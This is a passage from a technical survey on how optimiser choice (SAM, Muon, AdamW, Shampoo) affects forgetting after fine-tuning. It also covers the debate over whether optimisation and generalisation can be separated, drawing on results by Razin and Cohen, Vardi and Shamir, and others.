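The shared curve describes models before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on a new task but often raises it on the original text, which researchers call forgetting. Stronger fine-tuning usually increases both effects, so a fair comparison needs many runs from each pretrained model. One can then compare the least forgetting each model showed at each level of loss on the new task.

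*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* compares models of 20 million to 150 million parameters pretrained with SAM and with AdamW. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. But when the researchers fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code, loss on the original text rose by about 0.1 for models pretrained with SAM and 0.5 for those pretrained with AdamW, at the same loss on code.

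Models pretrained with SAM forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that slower training isn't the only reason SAM helped, though it could have contributed, since long pretraining can make models more fragile. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

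The effect of flatness can be explained more directly here than in the debate about generalisation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r from a minimum, the loss on the original text rises by about r²κ/2, where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. For r = 0.1, reducing the curvature from 20 to 10 reduces the rise from 0.1 to 0.05. The researchers measured this curvature and found it was lower after SAM. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially for AdamW models trained on many tokens, so it is better used as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

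Ordinary training settings had a similar effect. Lowering the step size over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 per cent, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting. Larger peak step sizes also reduced forgetting, even when they raised the pretraining loss. Engineers who tune these settings only for pretraining loss may therefore choose a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

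The researchers tested SAM on a larger scale by training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, for another 50 billion tokens. Its average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 with the usual recipe. After fine-tuning on mathematical problems from MetaMath, the SAM model lost 31 per cent less of its benchmark performance than the model trained with the usual recipe. Its drop in performance was also 40 per cent smaller when each weight was stored in four bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. But SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

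### Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning

Muon's faster pretraining does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026) compares the two optimisers in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had 30 million to 600 million parameters, and pretraining used 150 million to 154 billion tokens. The researchers fine-tuned on two sets of mathematical problems, an instruction dataset and a music dataset, and measured how much the models learned and forgot.

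When the researchers tuned each optimiser for pretraining loss, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at every amount of data. With little pretraining data, Muon models also learned more and forgot less during fine-tuning. With more data, AdamW models did better despite their higher pretraining loss. This reversal remained when the researchers chose the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning.

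Larger models reached the reversal sooner. On StackMathQA, one of the mathematical datasets, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter (9.6 billion tokens in total) for a 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 tokens per parameter (6 billion in total) for a 600-million-parameter model. The researchers suggest this is because, as models grew, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank and Muon models forgot increasingly more than AdamW models at the same loss on the new task.

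To explain the forgetting, they looked at the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a single prediction, they define

margin-to-spread ratio = (score of the correct token − average score of the wrong tokens) / standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores

Suppose the correct token scores 10. If three wrong tokens score 4, 5 and 6, the ratio is about 6.1. If they score 1, 5 and 9, their average is still 5 but the ratio is about 1.5, and a small change in the scores could put the highest-scoring wrong token above the correct one. Fine-tuning changes these scores, so a model with a higher ratio should keep more of its correct predictions.

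The researchers analysed this ratio for a simple memory, a square matrix that stores random facts. They proved that after one step from zero, the ratio under gradient descent divided by the ratio under Muon rises towards 3π/8, or about 1.18, as the number of facts per dimension grows. Gradient descent therefore gives the more robust memory when the matrix stores enough facts per dimension. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the ratio was higher under Muon when the matrix stored few facts and higher under gradient descent when it stored many.

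In the language models, too, Muon had the higher ratio with little pretraining data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with more. This fits the reversal in performance after fine-tuning but does not show that the ratio causes that reversal. The theorem compares Muon with gradient descent, not AdamW, and fine-tuning changes a model's scores systematically rather than at random. The two reversals also need not occur at the same amount of data.

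### Why other comparisons favour Muon

In June 2026 Ruan and colleagues reported that Muon learns features that transfer better than Adam's. They pretrained language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters, then fine-tuned all of them with Adam on three instruction datasets. The models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity on every dataset. In image classification, linear classifiers trained on frozen features from Muon were at least as accurate as those trained on features from Adam or SGD on all four datasets.

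This seems to contradict the reversal, and data quantity may not fully explain the difference. Ruan and colleagues used at least twice the data a standard scaling rule recommends, or roughly 40 tokens per parameter. On StackMathQA, AdamW overtook Muon at or below about that ratio for several model sizes, although the crossover depends on the dataset. A more likely explanation is that Ruan and colleagues measured perplexity on the new task but not how much the models forgot. They also gave the optimisers equal training budgets without matching pretraining loss, so Muon's advantage may come from its better fit to the pretraining text.

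The optimiser used for fine-tuning also affects later performance. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Muon and one with Adam, tuned to have similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text, separately with each optimiser. The table shows each model's perplexity after fine-tuning as a share of its perplexity before, so lower is better.

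| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, each model did best with the optimiser that had pretrained it. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the two optimisers favouring different norms and so producing differently structured weights. Switching optimisers then disrupts more of what the model has learned. LoRA limits this disruption by freezing the original weights and training only a small low-rank addition to them, and it narrowed the gap in both columns.

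A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers also matters for larger models. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.7 per cent with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon. With LoRA, both optimisers reached about 59.6 per cent.

A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers cannot easily explain why AdamW overtakes Muon, because the researchers fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimisers and used the best runs from either. They found neither consistently better for those models, which suggests that the effect of a mismatch depends on the task or the scale. A mismatch cannot explain Ruan and colleagues' result either, since fine-tuning with Adam should have put the Muon models at a disadvantage.

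The comparisons of Muon and Adam or AdamW are easier to reconcile when one separates what they measured:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmark loss before fine-tuning, at a given pretraining loss | No clear difference |
| Ruan and colleagues | Perplexity on the new task after fine-tuning, with equal pretraining budgets | Muon better |
| Qu and colleagues | Improvement in perplexity from fine-tuning, for models with similar benchmark scores | Best with the same optimiser in both stages |
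| *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* | Learning and forgetting together, with equal pretraining data | Muon better with little data, AdamW with more |

A Muon model can therefore start with a lower loss and reach a lower loss on a new task, yet lose more of its earlier abilities while learning it. Which optimiser is better depends on whether the user still needs those abilities. Someone who wants a model only for mathematics may not care if it gets worse at predicting web text.

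Forgetting also differs between optimisers in much smaller networks. Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, with the pixels in a different order each time. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version. At the end, the network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three versions. In another experiment, a network trained with Adam on two digits at a time ended up accurate only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

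Pascanu and colleagues offer these experiments as illustrations, more like thought experiments than tests. They suggest that networks trained with Shampoo forget less because their features occupy fewer dimensions, which leaves more room for later tasks. Ruan and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from Muon, which produced features that occupied more dimensions than Adam's and transferred better. The number of dimensions a network uses therefore does not reliably predict later performance, at least across such different tasks.

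In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of capability that AI developers could use to set common limits on their models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity does not capture much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

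## The claim that optimisation and generalisation cannot be separated

Language models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they learn later tasks and how much they forget, so the loss does not capture all the effects of training. Some researchers conclude that deep learning needs a different kind of theory, or different optimisers. Others accept the same facts but still treat optimisation and generalisation as separate problems.

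### The case against separation

Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in the 2019 talk *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?* that researchers must look beyond minimising a single cost function to understand deep learning, because the function's value does not fully capture what happens along the path of gradient descent. He returned to the subject that October in a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, *Is optimization the right language to understand deep learning?*

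One of Arora's examples was matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The model is a product of several matrices, and gradient descent trains it only to match the known entries. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe earlier experiments in which products of more matrices recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. The objective's value cannot explain this result, because the objective has no term for rank and infinitely many matrices bring it to zero. An explanation has to track how gradient descent changes the weights from their starting point.

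Arora's argument is about theory, while Pascanu and colleagues recommend that researchers design optimisers to favour particular kinds of solution, even if training takes longer. They argue that researchers borrowed their picture of training from convex optimisation and so judge optimisers almost entirely by speed. In their view, an optimiser biases training towards some solutions, just as an architecture does, because it limits which functions training can reach. For example, a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, but vanishing gradients may stop training from reaching the weights that would do so.

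Pascanu and colleagues give the example of an optimiser that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. Small weights then hardly change, so the network comes to rely on a few large ones and an engineer can delete the rest. They argue that no standard penalty could reproduce this effect exactly.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also finds "no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm" in deep learning. It contrasts this with cross-validation, where one can state the assumptions separately from the procedure.

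### The case for separation

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* argues that a proof that SGD brings a network's training loss to zero might not help explain why the network predicts well. SGD also reaches zero training loss on random labels, so a convergence proof can leave out whatever explains good prediction on the true labels.

This argument separates two questions but does not show that the choice of optimiser is irrelevant to generalisation. Arora starts from much the same fact, that a model with low loss need not predict well. The textbook itself derives a guarantee from which solution an optimiser finds. For a linear model that fits its n training examples exactly, SGD finds the minimum-norm fit w. If the expected error does not rise as examples are added, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most about R²‖w‖²/n, where R is the length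 of the longest example. The proof that SGD finds this fit is separate from the proof that the fit predicts well, so the same guarantee applies to any other solver that finds it.

The textbook also describes a standard workflow that separates the two problems. One chooses a convex objective that balances fit against complexity, minimises it with a standard solver and checks the result on held-out data. Deep-learning engineers often do something similar. They choose an optimiser for speed, then use validation data to tune weight decay, data augmentation and the length of training. If the optimiser tends to reach solutions that generalise poorly, this should show up in the validation score.

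In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues more generally that generalisation in deep learning needs no new theory. A flexible model can generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, and that preference can often be written as a penalty. In Wilson's example, a 15th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order coefficients did at least as well as the alternatives at every dataset size tested.

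Wilson also uses a bound that applies whichever optimiser trained the model. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population loss ≤ training loss + √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

P is the probability that a prior fixed before training assigns to the model. If the model compresses to C bits, log(1/P) is at most about 0.69C + 2 log C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.24 if the model compresses to 8,000 bits and 0.17 if it compresses to 4,000. Anyone can compute the bound from the training loss and the size of the compressed file, but the bound does not explain why one optimiser might find more compressible models than another at equal training loss.

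*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) concludes that SGD "does not appear to be the fundamental source of generalization". It cites a difference of at most a few per cent between SGD and plain gradient descent. That is a reason to look elsewhere for the main cause of generalisation, but a difference of a few per cent can still matter when an engineer chooses an optimiser.

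### Underdetermination and side effects

The argument for underdetermination is that many settings of a network's weights have the same training loss but some of them predict new data better than others, so training loss does not determine population loss. Neither side disputes this for networks trained repeatedly on a limited dataset. In one-pass training, however, settings with the same running training loss predict new data equally well.

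The argument for a side effect adds the optimiser:

1. Solutions with equal training loss can predict unequally well.
2. Changing the optimiser to gain speed generally changes the solution.
3. Under realistic tuning, this change is large enough to affect prediction.
4. Therefore, choosing an optimiser for speed also affects generalisation.

Neyshabur and colleagues give a reason to think the second premise holds. Each optimiser has its own measure of distance, which affects both how fast it is and which solutions it tends to find. In convex problems, for example, gradient descent is fast when a good solution is close to the starting point in Euclidean distance.

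Researchers mainly dispute the third premise. Choi and colleagues removed the best-known gap between SGD and Adam by tuning the schedule. Vasudeva and colleagues, however, found a gap of eight percentage points at matched training loss on artificial data. The deep bootstrap links optimisation and generalisation differently, attributing an optimiser's good generalisation to how quickly it learns from fresh data.

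Pascanu and colleagues support the second premise by contrasting networks with convex problems, where they say the optimiser affects only the speed of convergence. This is true if the problem has a single minimum and every optimiser runs until it gets there, but convexity guarantees neither condition. Least squares with more weights than examples is convex, yet gradient descent and Adam can end at different exact fits. Even with a single minimum, results can differ if one optimiser stops before reaching it, as one pass of SGD does in Burla and Livni's problem. The thesis of Pascanu and colleagues therefore applies to some convex problems too.

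### When an optimiser's preference is a penalty

The argument for irreplaceability is the most ambitious:

1. The optimiser's preference among solutions improves prediction.
2. No penalty, minimised by a neutral solver, would have the same effect.
3. Therefore, one cannot divide the work between a person who writes the objective and a person who minimises it.

The second premise is the disputed one here. If the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions is equivalent to a penalty, the problem can again be separated into an objective and a solver. This happens in linear regression, where gradient descent started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖².

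It also happens there for a simple version of the optimiser that favours sparse solutions. Suppose all weights are positive and each moves at a speed proportional to its own size, so that dwᵢ/dt = −wᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ. Then log wᵢ changes at the rate −∂L/∂wᵢ. In least squares the gradient is always a combination of the examples, so the total change in log w is one too. That is exactly the condition for minimising

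Σ [wᵢ log(wᵢ/sᵢ) − wᵢ]

among the exact fits, where sᵢ is the starting value of wᵢ. For the earlier training example with features (2, 1) and label 1, starting both weights at 0.01 leads to about (0.47, 0.07), compared with (0.40, 0.20) for gradient descent. An additive penalty thus reproduces the preference for sparse solutions, although it is not one of the usual penalties. The derivation fails for deep networks, so the claim made by Pascanu and colleagues may still hold there.

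Without some limit on what counts as a penalty, a suitable one always exists. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir point out that a penalty could be 0 at the weights gradient descent returns for a given dataset and 1 everywhere else. Writing down this penalty requires running gradient descent first. The impossibility theorems therefore consider penalties that someone could specify before seeing the training data.

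### A matrix problem that no norm explains

Razin and Cohen's proof uses a 2×2 matrix with top row (x, 1) and bottom row (1, 0). The task is to fill in x, the only unknown entry, and any value of x gives zero training loss. The model is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow from small random weights.

1. An exact fit has determinant x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, whatever x is.
2. If the layers start out balanced in size, the determinant of the product never changes sign during training.
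3. With common random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and it then stays positive.
4. Let c be the model's current value for the bottom-right entry. Once the other two known entries are close to 1, a positive determinant requires xc to be greater than about 1.
5. As the model fits the data, c approaches 0, so the size of x must grow without limit.

When the training loss, half the sum of squared errors, is 0.00005, c is at most 0.01 and x is at least about 100. When the loss is a hundredth of that, x is at least about 1,000. Every norm of the matrix grows without limit as x does, and the usual norms are smallest at x = 0. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the solution that any norm penalty would select.

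Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent is minimising rank instead. At x = 100 the matrix has singular values of about 100 and 0.01, so it is very close to rank 1. This preference can be useful if the hidden matrix has rank 1. For example, if the bottom-right entry is 0.1 instead of 0, the same argument gives an x of at least 10, and the matrix has rank 1 only when x = 10. Gradient descent is therefore pushed towards the right answer, while minimising the Euclidean norm would give x = 0.

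The theorem excludes norms but not every penalty, since one could add rank itself to the objective. But minimising rank is computationally hard in the worst case, so a penalty could describe the solutions gradient descent tends to find and still be a poor replacement for gradient descent.

The proof also covers only infinitely small steps and does not apply when the determinant starts out negative. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only a product of two matrices that starts at a multiple of the identity, though their experiments show the same growth in x for deeper products.

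The preference also depends on the model. If gradient descent adjusted the four entries directly, x would stay at its starting value, because the loss does not depend on it. Razin and Cohen therefore attribute implicit regularisation to the combination of optimiser and model. Pascanu and colleagues accept a related objection to their thesis, that changing how a model represents its weights may achieve whatever a change of optimiser can. A different model might therefore replace an optimiser even where no penalty can.

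### ReLU units and convex problems

Vardi and Shamir rule out a much wider class of penalties for a model with a single ReLU unit. Their three training examples are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three exactly whenever s ≤ 0. Gradient flow starting from zero ends at s = 0 when γ is 0, about −0.04 when γ is 1, and about −0.21 when γ is 5.

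If gradient flow minimised a fixed penalty, that penalty would have to be equally low at all three end points, because each fits all three datasets. Rotating and rescaling the data extends the argument to other weights. The penalty must then be the same everywhere except at zero, so minimising it cannot favour one nonzero solution over another.

Yet an ordinary penalty on the length of the weights gives nearly the same result. Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow started from zero ends at weights at most twice as long as the shortest weights that fit the data exactly. In the example with γ = 5, the weights are only about 0.1 per cent longer. The extension to a network with one hidden unit also depends on an assumption that Vardi and Shamir support with experiments but do not prove.

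Dauber and colleagues obtain similar results for convex problems. In one problem, the minima are the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and the closest to the origin is (0, 1). The loss slopes so that gradient descent from the origin first moves right, and it never moves back. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1). By varying this construction, they show that for every reasonable penalty there is a problem on which SGD's solution has a higher penalty than some other solution with no higher training loss.

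Dauber and colleagues also consider penalties suited to the distribution of the data. For each penalty, they take all solutions whose training loss and penalty are no higher than SGD's. They count the penalty as explaining generalisation only if this set is simple enough that any close fit chosen from it would predict well on every convex problem. They construct a distribution on which every penalty fails this test. The test is demanding, and they acknowledge that even when the set fails it, all the solutions in the set might predict well on the particular problem. The result also requires the number of weights to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples.

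### Copying an optimiser and replacing it

These theorems concern penalties that would reproduce an optimiser's choices. An engineer who wants to replace the optimiser needs only a penalty that leads to equally good predictions. In stochastic convex optimisation, an L2 penalty is enough, because exactly minimising the training loss plus this penalty gives predictions about as good as SGD's in the worst case. So in this setting, the second premise of the argument for irreplaceability is true if "the same effect" means the same solution, but not if it means equally good predictions.

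The replacement still needs a solver that runs long enough to minimise the penalised loss. Amir and colleagues showed that gradient descent on this loss can produce a model that predicts badly if it stops too soon, whereas without the penalty the danger is training for too long.

No known solver for deep networks is neutral, because when a penalised loss has many minima, any method used to minimise it will influence which one is reached. For example, the penalty that replaced SGD's noise on CIFAR-10 worked only with large gradient descent steps.
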